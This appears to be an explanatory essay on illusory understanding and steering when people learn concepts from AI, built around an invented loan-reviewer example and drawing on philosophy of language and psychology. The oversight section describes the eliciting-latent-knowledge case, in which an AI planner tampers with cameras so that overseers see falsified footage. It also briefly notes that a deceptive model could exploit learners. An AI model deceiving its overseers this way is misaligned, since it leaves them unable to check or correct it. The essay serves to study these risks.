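# Illusory understanding and manipulation when people learn concepts from AI

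## Learning concepts from an AI system, and two ways it can go wrong

People sometimes learn a concept, a new way of dividing up the cases they deal with, from an AI system, much as they might from a book or a colleague. Four chess grandmasters have studied ideas that researchers extracted from the chess program AlphaZero, and people now ask language models to explain law and statistics. Learning a concept this way carries two risks. The learner may believe she understands the concept when she is only following the system's use of it. Or she may understand it thoroughly, and it may lead her to judgments she would not otherwise have made. The subject draws on the philosophy of language, the psychology of explanation and research into the inner workings of neural networks.

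### What a concept does

A concept lets a person sort cases into groups and draw inferences about the cases in each group. Someone with the concept of a beak can pick out beaks on birds she has never seen, and can infer that an animal with a beak almost certainly lays eggs. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the source of the beak example, defines a concept as a "unit of knowledge", meaning information useful for some task, with everything irrelevant removed. That definition suits researchers who need to measure whether a concept has passed from one player to another. The two risks are easier to understand if sorting and inferring are kept separate, because a learner can do one but not the other.

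In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) represent a concept as a function *f* that takes a language model's input *x* and output *y* and returns a value *c*. For example, *f* might return "yes" whenever *y* answers *x* correctly. This captures exactly how a concept sorts cases, but not what people can infer from it, since *f* doesn't specify what to expect of a case once it has the value *c*. The paper also defines a *machine concept* as one whose value is determined by some function of the machine, such as "the model would judge this answer good". A learner who disagrees with the machine about such a concept is wrong, because the machine's judgment is the standard of correctness.

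Learning a fact adds one item to what a person believes, while learning a concept changes how she sorts every case she meets afterwards. Someone who hears that a firm's income fell last year already has the concepts of income and falling, and she can check the claim against the firm's accounts. A new concept is harder to check because a way of sorting cases is neither true nor false, although the inference that comes with it can be false.

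Concepts also apply beyond the examples a teacher uses. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), in a discussion of how new concepts arise, points out that "number" applies to any collection of objects, including those nobody has yet observed. So no list of examples, however long, conveys the whole concept, and a teacher and pupil who have agreed on every case so far may disagree on the next. Sharing a word for the concept doesn't solve this problem either. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue for coining new words for machine concepts, and they warn that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it.

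### What machines represent and people do not

In *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk at a workshop on AI alignment, Been Kim (2023) pictured what humans and machines represent as two overlapping circles. H contains humans' concepts, their knowledge and the capabilities these give them, and M contains the same for machines. The overlap is what both have, and the part of M outside H, written M − H, is what only machines have.

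Her example of something in M − H is a Go move. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo surprised expert players with its 37th move and went on to win. Kim said that players can explain the move in retrospect, in pages of detail, but do not know how to generalise it. In the terms above, they have a fact (the move was good) but lack the concept they would need to know when to play another like it.

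Kim compared the gap with one between cultures. The Korean word *jeong* means an affection somewhere between liking and love, never romantic, that grows only with time. To teach it, she would have to explain a good deal about Korean culture, and the listener would have to expand what he knows. People and machines have less in common than two people do, since they don't share even families or a wish to survive. Kim argued that if M and H coincided, it would be easier to get machines to act on human values, because people could state those values in shared terms. Currently, machines have no vocabulary for some of what people care about, and machine behaviour that surprises people is likely to come from M − H. She concluded that people should enlarge H, which she said "might be the only way", so that they understand machines better and can then build machines that communicate better with them.

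Part of her case rests on what happened when researchers ignored M − H. Feature attribution methods score each part of an input, such as each pixel of an image, for its influence on a network's output. In 2018 Kim and her collaborators found that these methods gave virtually indistinguishable pictures for a trained network and for one whose weights they had randomised, making its predictions meaningless. Kim thinks researchers had pretended M was H and deluded themselves that they might understand the machine. She may be right, but her own talk is also consistent with a more ordinary explanation. Researchers can recover the quantity they wanted by sampling a network's output around a given input, without any new concept, so a badly specified goal could account for much of the failure.

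There are two objections to the claim that people need new concepts. The first is that the overlap between H and M has grown as models have improved, and will keep growing until the gap closes. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the overlap grew while machines were approaching human performance, but that superhuman machines will probably widen the gap again. The second objection is that existing words are enough if descriptions can be as long as necessary. Hewitt and colleagues concede that such a description may exist for any machine concept, though it may be cumbersome. If so, much of M − H is teachable in principle. Kim was less sure of this when an audience member pressed her. She thought that M and H would never coincide, that some of M might be beyond current human intelligence, and that M was too big for anyone to learn all of it, so people would have to choose which parts to learn.

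*Beyond Fixed Representations* argues that current language models inherit their concepts from their training data and do not create new ones on their own initiative. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) found a word association that two models share but people do not. They trained a new word into the language model Gemma so that it produced single-sentence answers, then asked Gemma for synonyms of the word, one of which was "lack". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to ordinary questions, its average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. No English speaker uses "lack" this way, but the concept behind it is brevity, which everyone has. AlphaZero is a more likely source of unfamiliar concepts, because it learned chess by playing against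 itself and never saw a human game.

This dispute matters less to a learner than it might seem, because a concept that a model learned from specialist literature can be as new to her as one no human has ever had.

### Why oversight depends on learning

To oversee an AI system, people have to judge its claims and proposals before acting on them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a case where the overseers can't see enough to do this. One model predicts what a set of cameras will show, and a planner picks the actions whose predicted footage looks best. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The prediction model may then contain the information that the footage is false, while the people watching it see nothing wrong. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of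 the world and a human's. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) observes that an AI system's knowledge may far exceed its users', and that it may be hard to design a system to be honest about variables hidden from the person asking.

The overseers in the camera case know what tampering is, so one honest sentence would correct their mistake. An honest sentence that used a concept they lacked would not help them much, because they could not tell what would count for or against it. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues make a similar point about values. They argue that people and AI systems need to align the concepts they use to understand the world before anyone can try to align their values.

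An overseer in that position can take the claim on trust, reject it, or learn the concept, but she can judge the claim only if she learns the concept. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) treats this as a requirement on AI that does science, whose discoveries people should not have to accept on authority. When a human specialist uses an unfamiliar concept, the overseer can turn to textbooks and to rival specialists who will say if it is being misused. For a concept in M − H, the system itself may be the only teacher. Kim and colleagues propose that a language model do this teaching. It would work out what its user knows, then teach her its own concepts through conversation, using quizzes to find the gaps in her understanding. They accept that the method may miss important behaviour in a model that deceives, and that other ways of inspecting models may suit high-stakes uses better.

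The arrangement is odd even with an honest model, because the system under review is also training the reviewer. This is less of a problem in chess because games end in wins and losses, which is one of the reasons Kim gave for working on chess. But a bank that lends to a struggling firm may wait years to learn whether the loan was a mistake.

Finance is another field where people already take serious questions to AI. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations with the chatbot Claude.ai from April and May 2026. They found the system teaching in 67% of the conversations they could assess. Legal and financial guidance ranked highest of nine domains for stakes, with about 24% of its conversations in the top category, which covers irreversible tasks and those with major public, financial or legal consequences. The percentages are rough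 because a language model assigned the labels, using instructions the researchers had tuned on only ten hand-labelled conversations for each attribute. The 67% must also include many explanations that introduced no new concept.

### The loan reviewer

In an invented example, a bank employee reviews loan applications from small firms and has always refused firms whose income is falling. The bank brings in an AI system trained on its past loans, and the system teaches her a concept called "recoverable strain". A firm is under recoverable strain if its income is falling but it has a long trading history. The concept picks out some of the firms she used to refuse. She is also meant to infer from it, as the name suggests, that these firms will probably recover and repay their loans.

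She may label firms correctly only because she follows the AI. She sees the system's label beside each application, agrees with it every time, and can recite the definition. Then an unlabelled application arrives from a bakery with a forty-year-old name, which new owners bought last year and turned into a catering business. Whether it has a long trading history depends on why the history matters, for example as a sign of experienced management or of loyal customers. She has no idea, and asks the system. She has been *deferring* all along, using the concept while relying on the AI to determine what falls under it. Deferring isn't wrong in itself, and philosophers who study what it takes to possess a concept disagree about how much deference it allows. But she thought she could do without the system. To *grasp* a concept is to be able to apply it to new cases, draw its consequences and notice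 its misuse, all without help from its source. A person has an *illusory understanding* of a concept when she believes she grasps it but her unaided performance shows that she doesn't.

Trained people make a similar mistake with concepts that people invented. After Kim's talk, a questioner asked how to keep people from replacing new concepts for understanding machines with simpler ones, and gave the p-value as a warning. The p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect, but people keep reading it as confirmation of their hypothesis. Kim said she did not have an answer.

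The other risk can arise even when a reviewer understands the concept. She can work out where the bakery belongs and defend her answer, and she catches the mistake when the system applies the label to a firm that opened two years ago. But she also approves loans that she would otherwise refuse, although the applications have not changed. This is *steering*, a change in someone's judgment caused by which concept she received rather than by any change in the facts. If she had learned a different grouping of the same firms, she might still have refused the loans.

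Steering may help her. If old firms with falling income usually recover, she now makes better lending decisions than she did before. But she can't learn whether they usually recover just by understanding the concept. She can identify firms under "recoverable strain" without knowing whether such firms repay their loans, or whether this is the most useful way to group them. The most useful grouping may also depend on the user's goals. Kaj_Sotala (2019) suggests in *Concept Safety* that we think of concepts as tools for achieving our values, and a bank that wants more lending may need a different concept from a reviewer who wants fewer bad loans. Whether a particular case of steering is *manipulation*, meaning influence that is objectionable in its means or its aim, is a separate question.

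Either risk can occur without the other. Suppose the bank's rules still require the first reviewer to refuse every firm with falling income, so the label she puts in the file does not affect the decision. She has an illusion of understanding, but nobody has steered her. The concept has steered the second reviewer's decisions even though she has no such illusion. The two risks also need different remedies. More teaching and harder exercises could correct the first reviewer's illusion, but they would not reduce the second reviewer's approvals and might increase them by making her quicker to spot recoverable strain.

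Both risks can arise without the AI intending anything, though a deceptive system could exploit either. The system may have formed the concept of recoverable strain because that grouping predicted repayment in its training data, and the data may come from years when credit was cheap and most firms survived. The first reviewer's illusion requires only a clear definition and a label that is always on the screen. Kim and colleagues add that a model's picture of its user can affect its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways, even when the model is not working against the user.

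## Grasping a concept and deferring to whoever supplied it

The loan reviewer had to ask the system about the bakery, and philosophers of language consider this kind of reliance normal. Everyone uses some words while relying on other people to know what they apply to. According to an influential argument from the 1970s, people can still think with the corresponding concepts. If that is right, relying on a system to say what falls under a concept is not a defect in itself, and the reviewer's problem must be something else.

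### Words people use without being able to apply them

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that he could not tell an elm from a beech, and that his ideas of the two were exactly the same. Even so, his word "elm" applied only to elms, so if he called a beech an elm, he was wrong. Since nothing in his own mind distinguished the two kinds of tree, what his word applied to depended on other speakers who could tell them apart.

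Putnam called this the *division of linguistic labour*. Some people wear gold rings, others sell them, and a few can test whether a ring is really gold. All of them need the word "gold", but only the last group needs a way of recognising the metal. Putnam hypothesised that every linguistic community divides the labour like this for at least some of its words. Words like "chair" don't require it, since people can identify a chair without an expert.

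Even with this division of labour, Putnam thought that each speaker had to know a *stereotype*, a conventional description of a typical member of the kind. Someone who points at a snowball and asks if it is a tiger has not acquired the word "tiger". Putnam also thought that the community decided how much a stereotype should contain. English speakers have to be able to tell tigers from leopards, but they can know as little about elms as Putnam did. He imagined a people with stricter standards, who would say that anyone unable to recognise an elm did not know the word for it.

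A concept that an AI system has just introduced has no such standard. If someone asks whether a dam is a tiger, people laugh, and he finds out that he has misunderstood. But the loan reviewer may be the only person at her bank who uses "recoverable strain", in which case none of her colleagues knows enough to tell her if she has misunderstood it.

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extended the argument from words to thoughts. He described a patient who has many true beliefs about his arthritis, for instance that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. The patient also believes it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

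Burge then imagined the same patient in a different community. His body, his experiences and every word he has heard or spoken are the same, but the medical and dictionary definition of "arthritis" there also covers other ailments, including the one in his thigh. Burge concluded that this second patient has no beliefs about arthritis, because his word means something else. Only their social surroundings could have made the two patients' beliefs differ.

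The same argument applies to the bank. Suppose one system measures a firm's trading history from the year it was founded, and a rival system measures it from the year the present owners took over. Two reviewers, each taught by a different system, might write identical notes for months because they have not seen a firm like the bakery. On Burge's view, they could already mean different things by "recoverable strain" without either being able to tell.

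McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, maintains that the argument doesn't come close to showing what its proponents claim. The patient might instead have a private concept that covers thighs as well as joints, which would make his belief true, but then it is hard to explain why he accepts the doctor's correction rather than saying he meant something broader. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, few philosophers in the early 21st century denied Burge's general thesis that a person's thoughts depend partly on her surroundings. A reader who sides with McKinsey can still accept the point that matters for learning, that the patient relies on the doctor to say what counts as arthritis.

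### Beliefs held on someone's word

*Intuitive and reflective beliefs*, by the anthropologist Dan Sperber (1997), offers an account of how people believe something they only half understand. It distinguishes *intuitive* beliefs, which people use freely in their reasoning without considering how they got them, from *reflective* beliefs, which they hold inside another belief that gives a reason to accept them, such as "my teacher, who is reliable, told me this".

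Sperber's example is a girl, Lisa, whose science teacher tells her that there are millions of suns in the universe. Until then she had taken "Sun" to be the name of a single object. She trusts the teacher and is willing to repeat the sentence, and she can infer that there are many suns. But her intuitive belief is closer to "there are millions of 'suns', whatever the teacher means by that". In Sperber's terms, she can think about the concept but can't yet think with it.

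Some half-understood beliefs are temporary. Sperber's later blog post *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing* (2010) describes a child who hears about negative numbers for the first time and accepts them because her teacher says so, even though they don't fit what she thought numbers were. After enough exercises, her uncertainty disappears and she uses negative numbers without thinking of the teacher. Her trust kept the idea in her memory until she could understand it. Other ideas stay obscure for good. A child told that God is everywhere may believe it for life, though no exercise will settle what it means.

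Keeping the source attached to a belief is also a precaution. As Sperber pointed out, a person who reasons freely from a claim she half understands may contradict herself without noticing. And if the reviewer writes in a file that the bakery is under recoverable strain but leaves out "according to the system", her manager will take the judgment to be hers.

The anthropologist Maurice Bloch objected that people half understand nearly everything. He routinely puts compost on his garden, but if his cabbages fail he realises that he can't explain how compost makes them grow. Sperber replied that a practical understanding is enough, since people use the word "know" sensibly although philosophers have never agreed on a definition. The reply seems right about compost, because Bloch knows what to expect of it and notices when it doesn't work. The reviewer lacks even this practical understanding,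 since she can't say whether the concept covers the bakery. But Bloch has a point that the boundary between understanding and half-understanding is unclear, and Sperber allowed that there were borderline cases.

Lisa and the arthritis patient both depend on someone else to tell them what a word applies to. Lisa knows this because the word "suns" puzzled her as soon as she heard it. The patient doesn't realize his understanding is incomplete until the doctor corrects him.

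### What a person must be able to do

Other philosophers start from the thinker's abilities. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Christopher Peacocke proposed to define each concept by its *possession condition*, a statement of what someone must be able to do to have it. His simplest example is the concept expressed by "and". To possess it, a thinker must find certain steps in reasoning compelling without needing further justification. She must be ready to conclude "it is raining and it is cold" from "it is raining" and "it is cold", and to conclude each half from the combined sentence.

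*Inferentialists* take a related view of concepts in general. They hold that having a concept consists in mastering the inferences that lead to and from it. A parrot trained to squawk "red" at red cards may be as accurate as a child, but unlike the child, it cannot infer that a card is coloured or that the card isn't green. On this view, the parrot therefore lacks the concept.

These accounts conflict with Burge less than they seem to. Burge's patient has the concept of arthritis although he makes a basic error with it, and Peacocke allowed that people who defer to others can have beliefs involving concepts they haven't fully mastered. Putnam treated what determines a word's application and what an individual speaker can do as separate problems. Putnam and Burge explain how someone like Putnam can talk about elms without being able to recognize them, while Peacocke and the inferentialists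 describe what he would have to learn before anyone relied on him to identify one. An employer who relies on the loan reviewer's judgment needs to know about her abilities, whichever theory of meaning is right.

Alison Hills listed such abilities in *Understanding Why* (2016), which distinguishes understanding why something is so from merely knowing the reason. If a father tells his small daughter that the house burned down because of faulty wiring, she knows why it burned down, but she couldn't say what to look for in the next house. Hills argued that someone who understands why *p* is true, where *q* is the reason, has the relationship between the two under her control. She used *p′* and *q′* for a claim and a reason similar but not identical to the originals, so that the list would cover new cases as well as the one a person has already heard about.

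The list works, with some adaptation, for a concept learned from an AI. Here *p* stands for the claim that a particular firm is under recoverable strain, and *q* for the facts about the firm that make that claim true.

| Ability on Hills's list | What it requires of the loan reviewer |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why *p* | Follow the system's account of why a firm qualifies |
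| Explain why *p* in her own words | Say why the firm qualifies without reciting the definition, including why a long history matters |
| Conclude *p* from *q* | Classify a firm from its accounts and history, with the system's label hidden |
| Conclude *p′* from *q′* | Classify the bakery, which differs from the firms she learned from |
| Given *p*, supply the reason *q* | Learn only that a firm qualifies, then pick out the facts in its file that make it qualify |
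| Given *p′*, supply the reason *q′* | Do the same for an unfamiliar kind of firm, such as one that has just merged with another |

The checklist needs two additions. Hills wrote about reasoning between a fact and its explanation, but people also use a concept to predict what will happen in the cases it covers. So the reviewer should be able to infer, for instance, that a firm under recoverable strain will probably recover in time to repay its loan. She should also notice when a person or the system misapplies the concept. Someone could have all six of Hills's abilities when working alone and still accept a wrong label because a computer displayed it.

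Most philosophers agree that a person can memorise a correct explanation but not understand it, because she can't reason with it. That is enough to make the checklist useful, since reciting the definition satisfies none of its items. Some philosophers of science still think that such lists add little, because an account of what it is to know a good scientific explanation already covers everything important about understanding. Whoever designs the test also has to decide how many items are enough and how unfamiliar the new cases should be.

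### The argument that deference is harmless

If nearly everyone defers to experts about elms and gold, worrying about a reviewer who defers to an AI may seem overcautious. The argument has four premises.

1. People use many words without being able to tell what falls under them, and leave that to experts.
2. They can still think and communicate with those words.
3. This reliance does them little or no harm.
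4. A person who learns a concept from an AI system stands to it as the wearer of a gold ring stands to a metallurgist.

The conclusion is that deferring to the system does little or no harm either.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is more controversial, but the argument requires only a weak version of it. Putnam could clearly hold a conversation about elms, whatever one thinks about the contents of his mind.

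The third premise holds only under certain conditions, and Putnam named two of them. He said that buyers and sellers need not be able to recognise gold in a society where selling fake gold is uncommon and where anyone in doubt can easily consult an expert. A buyer in a market full of counterfeits ought to learn to test whether a ring is gold, or take someone with her who can.

Putnam's division of labour also requires somebody to do the testing. He compared the community to a factory where one job is telling real gold from fake. A customer doesn't need that skill because the metallurgist has it. But the bank employs the loan reviewer to judge applications, and may rely on her to catch the system's mistakes. If she defers to the system as well, nobody is testing its judgments. The same ignorance would be harmless in a bank clerk who only files the forms.

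The fourth premise is the weakest. A customer who doubts one metallurgist can take the ring to another, but an AI system may be the only one that has mastered the concept it teaches. *Opacity tasting with Dan and Maurice*, from the same online debate about half-understood beliefs, distinguishes two kinds of deference. A pupil defers to her teacher when she accepts that there are negative numbers, and to common knowledge when she accepts that the word "stone" refers to stones. Common knowledge also supports the teacher, through textbooks and other mathematicians, but a system that introduces its own concept has no comparable support.

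How serious this is depends on what "recoverable strain" refers to. It may refer to a real condition that certain firms share, as "water" refers to a particular substance. Putnam argued that "water" applied only to H₂O even in 1750, when no chemist could have distinguished it from an imaginary liquid that looked and tasted the same. Chemists later found out what water was, and could then have corrected anyone who had misapplied the word. Similarly, economists might later find out why some struggling firms recover, and show that the system had been mislabelling bakeries.

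Alternatively, the name may cover whatever the system labels with it. That makes it a machine concept in Kim and colleagues' sense, and a reviewer could never catch the system misapplying it. She could still find out that firms with the label don't repay their loans, because the labeling doesn't determine whether they repay. The best reason to keep the sorting and the inference apart when judging a concept from an AI is that outsiders can check the inference even if they can't check the sorting.

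So the argument from ordinary reliance fails as a general defence. But deferring to the system is no worse than deferring to a jeweller when its labels rarely matter or when other people check them.

### Whether more AI systems would help

One remedy is to ask another AI. If several systems had the concept, one could catch another's mistakes, as metallurgists do with each other. This helps less if the systems make the same mistakes.

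Suppose there is a fact about which firms are under recoverable strain, and two systems each mislabel 10% of firms. If their errors are independent, both are right about 81% of firms and both are wrong about 1%, so they agree on 82% of firms, and about 1.2% of the labels they agree on are wrong. If the second system mislabels half of the firms that the first mislabels, they agree on 90% of firms, and 5.6% of the shared labels are wrong. If both make exactly the same errors, they always agree, 10% of their shared labels are wrong, and the second opinion adds nothing. A reviewer who sees only that the systems agree can't tell which of the three situations she is in.

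There is reason to expect AI systems to share errors, because companies train them on much of the same text, and a bank might train two systems on the same loan records. If those records date from years of cheap credit, both systems could rate old firms too favorably. Hewitt and colleagues' experiment with the word "lack" shows that two models can share an association that English speakers don't have. The evidence is slight, since the experiment concerned one word and both models came from Google. But agreement between those two models about what "a lack answer" means would not have shown that they were using the English word correctly.

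If a second system learned "recoverable strain" from the first system's labels, it is closer to a pupil than to an independent expert. If it arrived at the same grouping by itself, from other banks' records, their agreement is better evidence that the grouping reflects something about firms. Even then, the two systems could later disagree. In Putnam's example, people use the word "jade" for two chemically different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, because they have the same texture. Two systems might likewise agree on every firm in the records because two different conditions happened to produce similar accounts.

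Some of the same doubts apply to human experts. They attend the same universities and read the same journals, and whole communities have been wrong together. Putnam mentioned the stereotype of a witch in New England three hundred years before he wrote, which helped people talk to others who believed in witches but did not make their beliefs about the world more accurate. An independent expert is most useful when she has her own way of testing the claim. A metallurgist can examine the metal, and an apprentice can learn to do the same. The closest a lender can come to this is to follow the firms and record which of them repay, but any number of AI systems can agree without doing so.

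Several systems are still better than one. When their answers differ, at least one system is wrong or is using a different concept, so the reviewer knows which cases to examine. She still has to understand the concept well enough herself to examine them.

### Three hard cases

Someone can have an incomplete grasp of a concept without deferring to whoever supplied it. Suppose a second reviewer classifies firms correctly without the system, even unusual ones, but can't say how she does it. She resembles a strong chess player who sees at once that a position is checkmate. Sperber contrasted such a player with a beginner who understands what checkmate is but has to work through the possible moves one by one. It would be odd to say that the beginner grasps the concept and the expert doesn't. The reviewer has much of the concept, and she isn't deferring, because the judgments are her own. But she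 will have difficulty when the system disagrees with her and the manager asks for reasons. She may also have picked up a cue that happens to fit so far, such as old-fashioned firm names, in which case the bakery's forty-year-old name would mislead her.

A third reviewer recites the definition perfectly but misapplies it, approving the catering business on the strength of the bakery's name. Most people would say that she has learned only a sentence, and she does badly at almost everything on the checklist except perhaps following an explanation. She is more dangerous than the employee who looked up every label, because she is confident enough not to consult the system at all. But she still depends on it in the way Burge describes. If it told her that the change of ownership mattered, she would give up her view, as the patient did, because she never had her own reason for drawing the line where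 she did.

The fourth and last reviewer is the opposite case. She can do everything on the checklist and remembers that she got the concept from an AI, but remembering the source doesn't count against her. Sperber described a student who first believes a theorem because her teacher vouches for it, and later because she understands the proof. She may always remember who taught it to her, but she no longer relies on the teacher's word. The reviewer is independent in the same way if she would stand by her answer when the AI contradicted it without a good reason.

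People can also forget their source without becoming independent of it. Sperber gave the example of a traveller who remembers the time of the last train to Oxford long after forgetting that a railway employee told him, though he never had any way of working it out himself. An employee who has used the label for years may likewise forget that she learned it by copying it from the screen.

Even the fourth reviewer may still trust the system's claim that firms under recoverable strain usually repay. This is a factual claim, and she can know that she is taking it on trust and could check it against the bank's repayment figures.

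Grasp therefore comes in degrees. A learner may be able to sort familiar firms before unusual ones, and to sort firms before she can explain her choices. She will usually rely on the system for the part she hasn't mastered, as Lisa relies on her teacher for the meaning of "suns". Lisa is under no illusion, since she knows that she doesn't fully understand what she has accepted. The first loan reviewer deferred to the system just as heavily, but under the illusion that she was using her own judgment.

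## Why people feel they understand when they do not

The loan reviewer who copied the system's labels could have hidden them for an afternoon and found that she couldn't do the work without them. She didn't think to try this because she felt she already understood. Psychologists documented this feeling well before people began learning concepts from AI systems, often by asking students how well they understood devices such as zippers.

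### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described what they called the *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people believe they can explain how things work in much more detail than they really can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a can opener and a zipper. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation of how each item works, showing how each step causes the next, and rated their understanding again. They also answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism and read an expert's explanation.

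People rated their understanding of how a zipper works lower once they had tried to explain it. Nobody had told them anything new about zippers by then, so they had only learned how well they understood them. Rozenblit and Keil's first experiment had just 16 participants, all Yale undergraduates, but researchers have since found the effect in children and in other adults, including experts.

Rozenblit and Keil also ran the same test on facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, and procedures such as cooking pasta. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) reports that the illusion was absent for procedures and much weaker for facts and film plots. General overconfidence therefore can't explain why people overrated their understanding of zippers, because it would have made them overrate their knowledge of how to cook pasta just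 as much.

In *Folkscience*, Keil (2003) attributes the illusion to properties that set explanations apart from other kinds of knowledge. Someone who tries to name the capital of Peru either comes up with a name or doesn't. An explanation has no clear end, because the parts of a mechanism have parts of their own. People also seldom have to explain things, so they have few chances to find out that they can't. And they usually have the object in front of them. They can work out a lot about a zipper by looking at it, and they mistake this for knowledge they already had.

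Some of the illusion may come from the wording of the question. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that people who say they understand zippers may only mean that they know what zippers do. English encourages this reading. As *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out, someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants to know which buttons to press, not how radio waves work. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz therefore had 83 students rate their understanding of a zipper and a hand-operated air pump, and told some of them to consider only the physical workings. These students' first ratings were closer to their later ones. The illusion disappeared for the pump and shrank for the zipper.

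It is also unclear what a falling rating means. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one phenomenon also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand an unrelated one. A person who fails to explain a zipper has learned nothing specific about earthquakes, so part of the fall must be a more general loss of confidence. A failed test is better evidence of an illusion than a lower rating, because the test shows what the person can't do.

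### What the limit implies for concepts

Rozenblit and Keil did not study concepts, which seem to fall under more than one of the kinds of knowledge they did study. Sorting cases is like carrying out a procedure, because someone who has tried it should have some idea of how it went. Saying why a case belongs in the group and what to expect of it is more like explaining a mechanism. If the results apply to concepts, a learner should be fairly good at judging whether she can sort firms but overrate her ability to explain why old firms recover.

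But the first loan reviewer was wrong about her sorting as well. A person who says she can cook pasta has usually done it herself, and remembers if it turned out badly. The reviewer has seen hundreds of correct labels, but the system supplied all of them. The label on the screen misleads her in the same way that the zipper in the participant's hand misleads the participant. If this is right, an AI system can create illusions about a kind of knowledge that people normally judge well, simply by doing the procedure for them while they watch.

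The wording of the question also matters. If a manager asks the reviewer whether she understands "recoverable strain", she will probably say yes, because she knows what the concept is for. She will probably answer more accurately if he asks whether she knows why a long trading history should make a firm more likely to recover.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz also asked some students, before they wrote their explanations, to list closely related kinds of object and state how these were like and unlike the one they had to explain. The researchers expected this to produce deeper explanations, but the explanations stayed shallow and the gap between the students' first and later ratings grew. Teachers often introduce a concept by comparing it with similar ones, as the bank's system might contrast recoverable strain with ordinary decline. This could make a learner more confident without improving her explanations,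 although the evidence comes from two household devices and the effect was clear only for the zipper.

A learner does not have to be able to explain everything. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) called laypeople's explanations remarkably coarse and full of gaps. He noted that scientists' explanations may not be so different, but that science still works because scientists know how to draw on what other people understand. The reviewer can likewise leave the economics of small firms to economists, as long as she knows she is doing so.

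### Where the feeling comes from

Fluency is the most obvious cause. When an explanation is easy to follow, listeners feel they could have given it themselves. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, people are especially likely to overestimate how much they understand when they have just had something explained to them. They assume that because they follow what happens, they also know how it happens.

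AI systems are very good at producing explanations of this kind. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts that explained the decisions of machine-learning models. Some charts came with a written explanation by a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol in the main analysis. These explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust in the system by 0.26. The people who had seen the fewest such charts before gained most. They may have understood more, since the charts are hard to read, but the researchers measured only how much people felt they understood.

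How easy an explanation is to follow can be a useful sign of whether the student or the teacher understands the subject. A student who finds a textbook easy has often learned something from it, and a muddled explanation from a human teacher hints that the teacher may be muddled too. Ease is a less reliable sign with language models because they write smoothly about things they get wrong. According to UC Irvine (2025), chatbots at that time did not automatically indicate how confident they were, so readers could not tell from the prose which answers were guesses.

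People also mistake knowledge they can easily look up for knowledge they have. In *Searching for explanations* (2015), Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil asked participants to rate how well they could explain various topics. Those who had just used the internet to look up explanations on unrelated topics rated themselves higher than those who had not searched, even though the search had taught them nothing about the topics they were rating.

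Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb found in 2016 that people can feel they understand something better just from being told that scientists understand it, without looking anything up. They described invented natural phenomena to participants, telling some that scientists understood the phenomena and others that scientists did not. No one received an explanation, but the first group rated their own understanding higher. The effect disappeared when participants were told that the scientists were keeping their explanation secret, which suggests that people count other people's knowledge as partly their own when they could access it.

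This is the psychological side of Putnam's division of linguistic labour. The bank's reviewer can get an answer from the system in a second. On Sloman and Rabb's account, she would probably rate her understanding lower if the bank told her the system would be unavailable from Monday.

In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argued that people can't investigate everything forever, so they use the feeling of clarity as a signal that they have thought about a matter enough. Anything that produces this feeling too early will make them stop before they find the flaws. In his account, the feeling responds to how easily people can categorize things, see connections, produce explanations and tell others about them. Real understanding makes all of this easier, but a system of ideas can do the same without being true. Nguyen's examples were conspiracy theories, which have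 an explanation for everything, and the standard numerical scores that bureaucracies use to rank people and projects.

Any new concept gives some of the same pleasure. Before the bank brought in its system, the struggling firms all looked much alike to the reviewer. Now she can divide them in two and give each applicant a reason. This would feel like progress whether the division were arbitrary or excellent, so she can't use the feeling to judge the division. Nguyen was mainly concerned with people who deliberately create a feeling of clarity, but a system trained only to be helpful could also produce it.

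In *The Guru Effect* (2010), Sperber tried to explain why readers often think a text is profound when they have failed to understand it. A reader who trusts an author assumes that a difficult passage is worth the effort. If she can't find a meaning that justifies the effort, she may conclude that the meaning is deeper than she can see. Other readers come to the same conclusion, and each takes the others' admiration as a further reason for her own.

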